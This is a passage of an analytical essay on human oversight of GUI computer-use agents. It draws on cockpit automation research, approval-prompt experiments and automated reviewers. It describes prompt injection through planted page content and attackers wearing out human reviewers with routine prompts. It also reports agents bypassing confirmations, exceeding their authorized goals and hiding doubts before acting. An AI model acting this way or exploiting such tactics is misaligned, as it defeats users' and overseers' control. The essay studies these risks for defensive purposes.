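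Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, an assumption that lets silent defects through. Others skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. Developers who didn't know the subject tended to trust the agent because they had little choice. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit".

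Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as practical adaptations to having too much to review, and the developers adjusted them to the stakes. One developer working on part of a larger system read and approved every line, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. We can't tell from the interviews how many errors each habit let through, but they show that experienced users may skip most of the record on purpose, so a more detailed log wouldn't necessarily get more attention.

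### Which failure does cockpit research cover?

Cockpit research is most informative about mistakes people miss because they don't look. In the gauge experiment, anyone who looked at the pointer could see a fault, but people missed faults when they had other work to do.

People who review agents' work miss many errors even when they have nothing else to do, as happened with the participants in Microsoft's third study and with the programmers. People could see that a pointer had moved just by paying attention. To see that a ticket price was an estimate, or that a program ignored refunds, they also had to know what to check and what the right result would look like.

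Some cockpit research covers the second failure too. The 747 pilots looked at a mode without understanding what it meant, and the pilots who got a false fire message shut down an engine because of it. But all of these pilots had been trained on what each indication meant, and those who saw the fire message had instruments in front of them that contradicted it. An agent's user may have to find the contradicting evidence on a page the agent never opened.

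The two failures combine. If l is the chance that a user looks at the evidence of a mistake, and j is the chance that they recognize it once they have looked, the chance of catching it is

l × j.

Most of these studies of agents mainly measured how often people recognize a mistake when they look at it (j), because participants had come to check the agent's work and had little else to do. In daily use, the share of the relevant work that people look at (l) will often be well below one. A traveler who looks at half of the pages that matter, and recognizes half of the mistakes on them, catches a quarter of the mistakes. Cockpit research helps predict how l will fall as an agent becomes more reliable or its user gets busier, but it helps much less in estimating j for a hotel booking or a spreadsheet.

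Measuring l and j separately is difficult, even with eye-tracking glasses. Dissanayake and colleagues had programmers wear them and found no reliable difference in gaze between people who fixed a silent defect and people who missed it. But participants weren't typing for 62 percent of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43 percent on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking in those pauses, which a log of clicks and keystrokes would show only as inactivity.

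## Where does a GUI agent differ from cockpit automation?

Cockpit research predicts when people stop monitoring automation. Whether GUI agent users will stop for the same reasons depends on how similar their situation is to a pilot's.

### The case for direct carry-over

Mitchell and colleagues make the fullest case that the cockpit findings apply directly. Developers build agents for tasks that nobody has specified step by step, so they can't list and test every sequence of actions in advance. The user therefore has to judge the agent's actions while it runs. But an agent produces plans, tool calls and text faster than anyone can review them, and most of it is routine. Users make quick judgments and approve from habit, and, as Bainbridge argued about industrial operators, they lose the skill they need when something unusual happens.

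Mitchell and colleagues describe a risk that has no counterpart in the cockpit. Developers often train and evaluate agents using signals from users, including approvals. If a tired user approves a confident summary without reading it, the approval counts as a success, and further training could favor summaries that are easy to skim. An autopilot doesn't become more persuasive because pilots accept what it does. Mitchell and colleagues give no case in which this feedback loop has happened.

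People adapted to search engines, but they may not adapt to agents the same way. A search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions the user is expected to authorize, and agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses.

The evidence that skills fade is uneven. Some of it comes from people who wrote essays with chatbots, and some from personal accounts posted online. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, by Ong, Merle and colleagues, describes better evidence from medicine. Endoscopists who regularly worked with an AI assistant became worse at detecting adenomas, a kind of growth in the bowel, without it. Their detection rate fell by 6 percentage points.

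Suppose that after the trip, the traveler tells an agent, "Send Alex $240 for the hotel." The traveler's contacts include Alex Morgan, who shared the room, and Alex Moran, who once bought a bicycle from the traveler. The agent picks Moran. The argument about inattention carries over from the cockpit to this mistake, but the argument about lost skill hardly does, because knowing which Alex shared the room isn't a skill that fades with disuse.

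### Time to stop and think

An aircraft keeps flying while its crew work out what is wrong, and at Bangalore the crew had ten seconds. According to Ong and colleagues, pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing should reduce it step by step, or disengage it and fly manually. The traveler using a GUI agent can leave the payment page open, look up the hotel messages and come back after lunch.

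A pause should improve oversight, but only for people who use the time. Yan's participants had no aircraft to fly and still took only about 8 seconds per decision. None of the agent studies described so far varied how long people had to answer, so the benefit of a pause is an inference.

Pausing is also risky when the situation can change in the meantime. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, includes some in which a new email or chat message arrives midway and changes what the agent should do. If the traveler approves the payment the next morning, Morgan may already have written to say that someone else covered the hotel.

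### Undoing a mistake

Users can reverse many of an agent's actions, such as moving a file or putting an item in a shopping cart. Pilots can reverse some errors too, for example by climbing back to the right altitude, so this is a difference of degree.

An undo button helps only if the traveler notices the mistake in time. If they would notice and recover four out of five wrong transfers, the average loss per wrong transfer falls from $240 to $48. By the earlier rule for when a check is worth making, the smaller loss also makes it reasonable to check less beforehand, so an undo button can improve the outcome while making people less careful.

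That becomes dangerous if users are wrong about what they can undo. The traveler may not learn that the money went to Moran until Morgan asks for it, and getting it back may then depend on Moran's goodwill. This is also an inference, because the agent studies didn't compare reversible and irreversible actions.

### A permission request is not an alarm

The habit of following the machine is more dangerous with permission requests than with alarms, because people who defer to a request let the agent go ahead, while people who defer to an alarm stop and deal with a possible problem. Following an alarm can also do harm, as it did when pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire message. Ignoring a permission request, however, is safer than ignoring an alarm. If a user ignores a request to approve a payment, the money stays in the account, whereas a fault continues if a pilot ignores the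 alarm.

The bigger problem is that the agent, having already decided that "Alex" means Moran, may also write the prompt. The traveler might then see "Send $240 to Alex for the hotel?", which could mean either Alex and gives no reason to object.

Hossain and colleagues designed their most informative prompt to avoid this. A separate recorder logs the agent's actual calls and tracks which data went into which file, without relying on the agent's description. The prompt takes the recipient from this log. When the log is incomplete, the monitoring software returns "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe. In a test without human participants, the software detected 89 percent of 120 violations, so even an independent source can miss roughly one violation in ten and leave the user unaware of it.

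Aircraft systems also have explicit limits. Ong and colleagues give the example of automatic landing systems, which pilots may not use above a maximum crosswind. Agents have no limits that clear, and they are poor at recognizing their own failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 15 models to rate their confidence after each task. Average confidence was closer to the actual success rate in recent models than in older ones. But on a benchmark of general research tasks, recent models' confidence ratings were not noticeably better at distinguishing successes from failures, and those of some of the newest models were worse. An agent that asks only when it is unsure won't ask about Moran if it is confidently wrong.

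Sometimes no request appears at all. Operator's egg purchase, which Rabanser and colleagues also cite, bypassed the user's confirmation.

### Training, crews and independent instruments

Airlines select and train their pilots, and regulators require pilots to keep training. The European Union requires 48 hours in simulators every three years, according to Ong and colleagues. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that instructors routinely inject faults into these sessions so that pilots practice diagnosing problems as well as flying by hand. In flight, pilots can also stay engaged by regularly comparing altitude, fuel and time to destination with the flight plan. Travelers who use a GUI agent go through no similar selection or training, and nobody asks them to make similar checks.

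Drivers of partly automated cars fall between pilots and GUI agent users. They have no special training, like agent users, and they can't pause, like pilots. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that drivers sometimes receive new automated features through a software update with written notes and no exam. Studies have found that people who learn such systems only by using them can misunderstand or misuse them after a few encounters. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, admitted to missing highway exits while absorbed in emails and calls when he tested the company's Autopilot. US regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role.

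These cases suggest that untrained people will do worse than pilots, but they don't show how much training would help, because no trained group used the same cars. The pilots who couldn't explain how to abort a takeoff had all received formal training on their automation.

A second crew member can also catch errors. If two people each catch half of the errors independently, together they catch three-quarters. But if the second accepts the first one's judgment, they catch only half. At Tenerife airport in 1977, junior crew members' reluctance to challenge their captain contributed to the deadliest accident in aviation history.

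The traveler has no second crew member and also wants the task finished. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organizations avoid having the person who benefits from an agent's work also approve it, but someone paying back a friend can't divide the roles that way. The hotel messages and the banking app provide independent evidence, but the traveler has to suspect a problem before checking them, whereas pilots have their instruments in front of them.

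All of this should make oversight worse for agent users. The comparison with drivers supports that prediction, but no study has compared trained and untrained users of the same GUI agent.

### Mistakes the user is well placed to judge

According to one account in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar, an effective overseer needs enough control over the system, access to the relevant facts and suitable intentions. The traveler has control, because nothing happens without approval, and has a good reason to care about the $240. The traveler is weakest on access to the facts, but for one common kind of mistake already knows the most important one.

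Agents often fail because the user's instructions are unclear. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents three times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of mostly short desktop tasks, with the original instructions and with versions rewritten to clarify what counted as success. The share of tasks completed all three times rose from 45 to 58 percent for a GPT-5 agent, from 61 to 67 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only from 36 to 38 percent for Kimi. The rewritten instructions drew on the benchmark's scoring rules, so they were probably clearer than anything a user would type. Still, the gains suggest that many failures come from missing information that a user could supply.

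Agents don't reliably ask the user for information they lack. *OSWorld 2.0* provides a simulated user who can answer questions in some tasks, but reports that agents often guess instead.

This should make oversight better than in a cockpit. An automated reviewer may have no way to tell which Alex shared the room, but the traveler can answer at once if the prompt shows the full name. Hossain and colleagues' experiment indicates how much such details help. The first and last rows are the two groups described earlier:

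| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, but the overall trend is clear. A payment to the wrong person is what Hossain and colleagues call a local violation, one that the action's own details reveal. With the most informative prompt, volunteers still approved 7 of 40 local violations. The traveler should do better, because the traveler knows Morgan personally, while the volunteers were enforcing instructions the researchers had written.

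That advantage disappears when the user has no clear intention. For example, if someone asks an agent to pay "whoever fixed the boiler" and it finds two names, they may not recognize either.

### Hostile content

Most cockpit research concerns accidental faults and misunderstandings, but a GUI agent reads pages and messages that strangers can write, and some strangers use prompt injection to redirect it. A planted message about where to send Alex's money might lead the agent to choose Moran, and the confirmation prompt could still look entirely normal.

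An attacker can also choose the errors that people are worst at catching. Suppose a user misses 10 percent of wrong amounts and 60 percent of wrong recipients with similar names. If accidental errors are split evenly between the two, the user misses 35 percent of them. An attacker who always uses a similar name succeeds 60 percent of the time. A hit rate measured on accidental errors can therefore overstate how well users catch attacks.

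Hostile content should make oversight worse, and some evidence suggests it does. A 2026 study by Li and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that people rarely notice when someone uses a compromised agent to deceive them.

Models are getting better at resisting prompt-injection attacks. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a benchmark of these attacks from the security company Gray Swan. Fewer attacks should then reach users, but research on rare targets suggests that users will miss a larger share of the ones that do.

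### Different runs and new versions

US aviation regulators require flight-critical software to be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same result. A GUI agent can complete a task on one run and fail it on the next. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran one agent ten times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on about 78 percent of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36 percent. An agent that paid Morgan correctly in the spring could pick Moran in the fall after the same request.

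Agents perform more consistently on short tasks. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on single parts of an interface, ran several agents twice on the same 278 tasks. Each agent's success rate changed by at most 1.4 percentage points between runs, and in the two results reported in detail, the agent passed largely the same tasks both times. The inconsistency on longer tasks therefore probably builds up over many steps.

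An agent that fails at random around a steady average may not keep users alert the way varying reliability did in the gauge experiment, where good and bad performance came in stretches long enough to notice. Such an agent is more like the experiment's program with constant reliability.

Model updates bring larger changes. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 is dated September 1. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced version 5.2 on November 9. A user who saw the agent take 270 actions without a mistake in August had evidence about a model that Anthropic had replaced twice by mid-November.

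Even experts can be surprised by a new model. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Fable 5, two days after its release, to find the cause of a display glitch. Willison left the computer and came back to find the agent opening browser windows without being asked.

Updates should make oversight worse if people carry their trust over from the old version. Kahn and colleagues cite a study that points this way, in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system tended to bring that level of trust to other systems. An update usually makes an agent better overall, but it can introduce mistakes the user hasn't learned to look for.

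### Do agents fail often enough to keep users alert?

Agents now usually succeed on short tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which tracks a corrected version of OSWorld, showed the best system at 90.2 percent in August 2026 and Claude Fable 5 at 86 percent. The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* are much harder and take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In June, the best agent fully completed 20.6 percent of them.

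Scores on the long tasks have risen quickly. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7 percent for full completion, though Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, gives only partial credit scores for the long tasks, 72.6 percent for Astra and 65.7 percent for its predecessor. The average time per task fell from 75 to 40 minutes.

These results give a rough error rate per action. If an agent completes a share s of its tasks, each taking n actions, and a single uncorrected error ruins a task, the error rate is

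1 − s^(1/n).

| Test | Tasks fully completed | Actions per task | Errors that ruin a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks, Claude Fable 5 | 86% | About 30 | 1 in 200 actions |
| Long tasks, best agent in June | 20.6% | About 300 | 1 in 190 actions |
| Long tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | About 300, if unchanged | 1 in 340 actions |

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which they aren't, so its results are meaningful only to an order of magnitude. It still suggests why an agent can seem dependable on short tasks and then fail most long ones.

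Failures at these rates probably won't be enough to keep users alert. Fable 5 fails 14 percent of the short tasks, about the same rate as the better program in the gauge experiment. People missed most of that program's failures when its reliability was constant.

Agent users may see more of the failures than those participants did, because an unfinished spreadsheet is hard to overlook. But users learn little from such failures about how the agent handles payments. Rabanser and colleagues also tested agents in simulated customer service, where they could issue refunds and change bookings. Severe violations were rare in the most capable models, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind in every model. These agents called software tools instead of clicking on a screen, but a user of a similar GUI agent could see many harmless failures and very few expensive ones.

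Progress is also uneven. Over two years of model releases, Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability, which includes consistency and tolerance of rephrased requests, improved much less than accuracy. By contrast, OpenAI reports that in a test of how models respond to difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized goals in 48 percent of cases without the safeguards used in its products, while Astra did so in none. That improvement should reduce overreach, but it doesn't directly address an agent that stays within its instructions and misunderstands "Alex".

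As agents improve, each user will see fewer serious mistakes. Suppose the traveler makes five payments a week through an agent, and 1 in 200 goes to the wrong person. About 27 percent of such users would see no wrong payment in the first year. If the rate fell to 1 in 2,000, about 88 percent would see none. At that rate, a million users would still send about 130,000 payments a year to the wrong person, but most users would not have learned from experience to check the name.

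### Certification, incident reports and Article 14

Pilots don't have to discover failure rates for themselves. The FAA's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues, and manufacturers must certify their systems before airlines can use them. Some tools for writing aircraft software also need approval. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) describes a formal process that is stricter for tools that could do more damage if faulty. Incident reporting lets pilots learn from failures they have never seen. Ong and colleagues credit aviation with a "just culture", in which people can report honest mistakes without expecting punishment.

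Agents have no equivalent system, which should make oversight worse. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organizations set minimum standards for consistency and safety before deploying an agent, and that they report and analyze incidents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes something closer to a certificate for financial agents. Testers would set the lowest acceptable results in advance, run each task repeatedly, and report each measure separately so that a high average couldn't hide frequent payments to the wrong person. A good profile would help the traveler judge how much attention a payment needs better than a few months of personal experience would, though it wouldn't make the traveler more attentive.

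Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems. It aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and requires that a person be able to intervene while the system is in use, for example by stopping it. According to a legal talk summarized by Langer and colleagues, the Act specifies little about technical design, so the developer chooses suitable oversight measures. Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

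This is closer to how aviation treats pilots than anything else that applies to agents, but it doesn't cover the traveler, because the Act doesn't require people who use AI privately to oversee it. So nobody has to train the traveler to check which Alex is getting the money. A company that pays its suppliers through the same agent would have these duties only if that use counted as high-risk. The talk also didn't settle how human oversight should work for more autonomous agents.

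## How often should an agent ask, and which safeguards work?

An agent that asks more often gives its user more chances to catch a mistake, but it also takes more of the user's time, and each question probably gets less attention. Two recent models are designed to find the best balance. One treats the user's time as the drawback of asking, and the other treats attention as something that runs out.

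### Scheduling checks to save time

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise three real agents. When a result looked wrong, people usually confirmed that there was a problem, read the history from the start to diagnose it, told the agent how to correct it, and then waited while the agent redid everything from the corrected step on. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one participant said they would "rather do it myself" than check every step.

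The model places checkpoints so that this sequence takes as little time as possible on average. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next checkpoint is at step j. If every step takes equally long, the expected time to get from there to a correct result is

T[i, j] = c + P(i, j) · V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) · [(m − i)d + e + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)],

where the sum covers each step m from i + 1 to j. The user spends c confirming the result at the checkpoint, d inspecting each step to find an error, and e explaining the correction, and the agent takes r to redo each step. P(i, j) is the chance that every step since the last check was right, and V is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end. A longer gap between checkpoints saves confirmations but makes each error more expensive, because the user has more steps to search and the agent has more to redo.

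A simpler formula gives roughly the same answer when errors are rare. If each step is wrong with probability q, a gap of n steps costs c/n per step in confirmations and about qn(d + r)/2 per step in repairs, since an error is on average halfway back. The total is lowest at

n = √(2c / (q(d + r))).

For image editing, Zhou and colleagues assumed 10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one:

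| Share of actions that are wrong | Actions between checks |
|---|---|
| 9 in 100 | About 4 |
| 1 in 100 | About 12 |
| 1 in 200 | About 18 |
| 1 in 2,000 | About 55 |

An agent that makes a quarter as many errors should therefore ask about half as often.

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled checkpoints cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5 percent, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks where the error occurred early, which took about 29 percent less time. Tasks took 2 percent less time when the error came in the middle and 4.5 percent more when it came late.

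The study shows that checkpoints can save time with an error-prone agent, but it is weak evidence on whether people will keep checking a reliable one. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, so checking was nearly always useful. The model is also based on the assumption that users notice every error at a checkpoint, but participants in the first study, which used real agents, failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

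The model also optimizes only for time. Under its formula, a ten-step rebooking by an agent that gets 1 action in 200 wrong would get only one check, at the end, after the airline has charged the card. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. Their formula is more useful for steps the agent can redo, such as choosing the flight and filling in the forms.

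### A reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a program that scores each of an agent's actions for risk and asks a person about those above a threshold. The person's chance of stopping a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of prompts they have had so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)).

C is the number of prompts the person can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the person catches everything up to the 25th prompt, 60 percent at the 45th, and 20 percent from the 65th on.

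Turan applied this formula to 125 coding-agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and varied the threshold:

| Prompts before tiring | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the agent always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, asking about every action was less safe than asking about roughly two-thirds of them. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so this result isn't evidence about people. The safest shares of actions to ask about also don't apply to everyday work, because a person should have reviewed or blocked 83 of the 125 actions. Fatigue explains only a small part of what Anthropic's testers missed, because they missed most of the dangerous commands from the start.

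In the model, asking less often improves safety only if the program can identify harmless actions. Under Turan's formula, even an exhausted person has a 1 in 5 chance of catching a dangerous action, so every extra prompt adds some protection. If C is 25 and the program skips half of the actions at random, the person reads the rest more carefully but still catches about a fifth fewer dangerous actions overall.

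An attacker could tire the reviewer on purpose. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker placed one malicious action after a series of routine ones. When the program asked the reviewer to confirm 88 percent of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40 percent of the time after 50 of them. When it asked about only 26 percent, the attack didn't begin to succeed until after about 100 routine actions. A malicious website might try something similar by making a GUI agent ask several pointless questions before the one that matters.

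### When a selective trigger beats asking about everything

Anthropic's testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands when routine commands also triggered prompts. Suppose that a program showed them only suspicious actions, including 90 percent of the dangerous ones. If they caught a share h of the dangerous actions they saw, they would stop 0.9h of the total. They would do better than before if

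h > 0.136 / 0.9 ≈ 15.1%.

The bar is higher for more careful people and for less sensitive triggers:

| Caught when asked about everything | Needed if the trigger flags 90% | Needed if it flags 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 15.1% | 27.2% |
| 60% | 66.7% | Impossible |
| 95% | Impossible | Impossible |

The calculation assumes that actions the trigger doesn't flag go ahead without the user seeing them, that they do no more harm on average than those it flags, and that the testers' hit rate applies to ordinary users. The 90 percent figure is only an illustration.

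People like the testers might just meet the threshold. They caught about 17 percent early in their sessions, so a trigger that kept them at that level would stop 15.3 percent of all dangerous commands. But people may not read more carefully when they get fewer prompts. In Yan's study, people with an automated reviewer caught no more of the overreach they were asked about than people who had to approve everything.

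Someone who runs several agents has another problem, because each agent's question can delay the answer to another's. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that each lack a piece of information, such as the traveler's seat preference. An agent can search old records for it, ask the user, or get on with other work. If the records contain the answer with probability p, and a search finds an answer that is there with probability α, then after k failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

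q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

With p at 0.6 and α at 0.5, the chance that a search succeeds falls from 30 percent on the first try to 21 percent on the second and 14 percent on the third, so the agent should soon give up and ask. An agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking earlier, since it can keep working while it waits for an answer. In simulations, a scheduling rule that accounted for how tasks delay one another cut costs by an average of 18 to 31 percent compared with three standard rules. The model covers requests for information, not approvals, and assumes that the user always answers correctly.

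### Fewer questions, better chosen

Control rooms rank their alarms so that only about 5 percent have high priority. An agent could likewise ask only about the actions that matter most, but its designers have to decide which those are, and the stakes alone may not be a sufficient guide. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using OpenClaw, participants most wanted confirmation for a task whose effects were irreversible and visible to other people, which seems to be why it stood out. They were much less concerned about the task the researchers had presented as having the highest stakes. The two tasks differed in several ways, so the study can't show which difference mattered.

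Software can also reuse an earlier approval. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a tool called Conleash, which doesn't ask again about actions that fall within a boundary the user has already approved. Of its 16 participants, 13 admitted to clicking "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. A boundary such as "up to $50, to this airline" would permit less than "Always Allow" does. But the study's evidence that boundaries reduce interruptions is stronger than its evidence that they help people catch more harmful actions, and Yan's participants let more overreach through when they wrote their own rules.

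Asking users to approve a plan has more direct support. In the comparison of four ways to supervise GUI agents, agents ran into fewer problems under plan-based strategies, although users were not much better at stopping the problems that remained. Zhou and colleagues' results also support early checks. The traveler should therefore see the plan before the agent starts, and still see the payment before it goes through, because an extra bag may not be in the plan.

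### Showing the consequences

A prompt can also help the user by stating an action's consequences. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved less than half as many unsafe requests when the prompt showed the consequences, the user's instruction and the history. Most of the improvement came from the added information.

The fuller prompts were also more tiring. Average workload scores rose from 27 to 43 on a 100-point scale, which matters if people see dozens of prompts a day. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, the statement of consequences worked no better than a plain log of the same facts. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each.

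Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause automation bias, and they haven't yet tested whether people would notice one. For the $240 hotel payment, the safest source for the summary is the payment form rather than the agent's own description of the payment.

### Varying the warnings and planting tests

Vance and colleagues found in their phone experiment that changing a warning's appearance slows habituation. Their statistical model implies that the odds of a correct rejection fell by about 2.7 percent with each unchanging warning and 1.2 percent with each changing one. This is good evidence from a realistic setting, but the students saw only about five warnings a day, while a Claude Code user in Manual mode can see that many in a few minutes.

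Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and tell screeners afterward whether they caught them. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in agents' work too, and giving people who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Software could plant the errors safely by changing only the text on the screen, as in Anthropic's experiment.

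Planted tests make it worthwhile for users to check each prompt. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the software adds one test for every 50 prompts, the share that users should refuse rises from 0.1 to about 2 percent. The tests also show users how well they spot harmful prompts. A user would face about 20 tests in 1,000 prompts but would need about 20,000 prompts to see 20 real cases.

Nobody appears to have tested whether this makes agent users more careful. The closest evidence is that programmers found more silent defects after seeing which ones they had missed, though practice may explain some of the improvement. Planted tests seem better suited to companies than to homes, where a fake payment request might alarm people. Even at work, Mitchell and colleagues note, the results amount to surveillance, and managers could use them to judge staff.

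### Returning control, showing the mode and allowing undo

Cockpit research supports handing a task back to people from time to time. In Parasuraman's laboratory experiments, people monitored automation better if they sometimes had to do the task themselves. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI for the same reason, and also to preserve skills. For accountants or programmers, such practice could be worth the lost time. It makes less sense for travelers, who would have to book some flights by hand just to stay alert when an agent books the others.

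A clear display of the agent's mode is easy to add and worth having, but cockpit studies give little reason to rely on it. Pilots often miss changes on their mode display, or read it without working out what it means. An agent could instead state the consequence where the user is about to act, for example by showing "will pay without asking" beside the button that starts the booking. This suggestion is an inference from cockpit studies, and no published study seems to have tested it on agent users.

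Undo limits the harm from a mistake that the user notices in time. But agents may take more risks when an action is reversible. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests where something they hadn't checked could make the action wrong, such as a second record that fits the request. In one version of the test, 4 of 13 agents went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the researchers replaced an irreversible action with a reversible one.

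It is reasonable for an agent to act first if it then tells the user about the doubt. But in another version of the test, 11 of the 12 agents that acted mentioned the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted. An undo button doesn't much help a traveler who doesn't know there were two people called Alex. A delay before the payment goes out, with the recipient's full name on the screen, would give the traveler the time and information to cancel it.

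### How an automated reviewer works

In Claude Code's Auto mode, fixed rules first allow actions with little potential for harm, such as reading files or editing files inside the project. The reviewer checks the rest in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning toward blocking. If it flags the action, it looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and removes the content so that instructions planted in it can't reach the reviewer. A separate program scans that content for prompt injection and warns the agent if it finds any. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to work around the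 block.

Anthropic published results for both stages in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreach missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks but lets more harmful actions through. If 5 actions in 1,000 are harmful and the reviewer misses 17 percent of them, it will block about eight actions, roughly half of them correctly. The ratio for the prompts in the earlier example was 1 in 23.

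In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had approved. For example, it might accept "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Users have an advantage over the reviewer here because they know what they meant. Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information about its surroundings. In tests with simulated attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, this cut the share it missed from 12 to 7 percent.

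Some automated reviewers, such as Hossain and colleagues' monitor, track data instead of judging intentions. When the monitor could block actions without asking anyone, one agent's unauthorized actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, and the agent completed 100 harmless tasks instead of 104. The monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps when its records were complete, but only 51 when they were incomplete. Its records would probably be incomplete with GUI agents too, because a click leaves much less of a record than a command to send a named file.

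### Fewer harmful actions in flagged sessions

The reviewer also did better in Anthropic's data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in Auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity, though the data came only from accounts that had agreed to share it.

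These percentages could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of them harmful, and the safety systems flagged all 24. If they also flagged 356 harmless manual sessions, 6.3 percent of the flagged manual sessions would be harmful. If they also flagged 976 harmless Auto sessions, perhaps because a blocked action was enough to trigger a flag, the Auto figure would be 2.4 percent. Anthropic hasn't published how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so how much this affects the percentages is unknown.

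Users chose their own mode, which could bias the comparison in either direction. They may keep manual approval for riskier work, but Auto sessions can run longer without interruption, giving them more opportunities to go wrong. The comparison makes it less likely that Auto is much worse in practice. A convincing test would assign users to a mode at random and count harmful actions in all their sessions.

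### Reviewers on GUI actions

A reviewer that doesn't see the screen can judge a command to delete a folder, but it can't tell much from the coordinates of a click. A reviewer for GUI agents may therefore need to see the page, including any text that an attacker has put there.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested how well reviewers could classify 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. The reviewers received a screenshot, a structured description of the page and the user's request. The best reviewer, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was right 79.9 percent of the time. The reviewers' accuracy was only 43 to 57 percent on actions from tasks where the danger depended on what was on the computer.

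The researchers then let an agent carry out 45 tasks of that kind. In one, the user asked it to clear their YouTube history, and it was supposed to keep the browser's records of other sites. The agent finished 17 tasks unsafely without a reviewer and 15 with the Gemini reviewer. The reviewer made one unsafe run safe and halted another, but it also halted a run that had been going well. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

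Asking the agent itself to reconsider can also help. *SEAM* (2026) brought GUI agents to the page where they were about to commit to an action, then asked them whether the action should go ahead. This reduced harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 percentage points, and it reduced completion of harmless tasks by less than 3 points. Harmful confirmations fell by 17 to 27 points when the fact that should have stopped the agent was on the page. When the agent had read that fact in an email several steps earlier, asking made almost no difference. A final check on the hotel payment would therefore work better if the software showed the original message about Alex Morgan beside the payment form.

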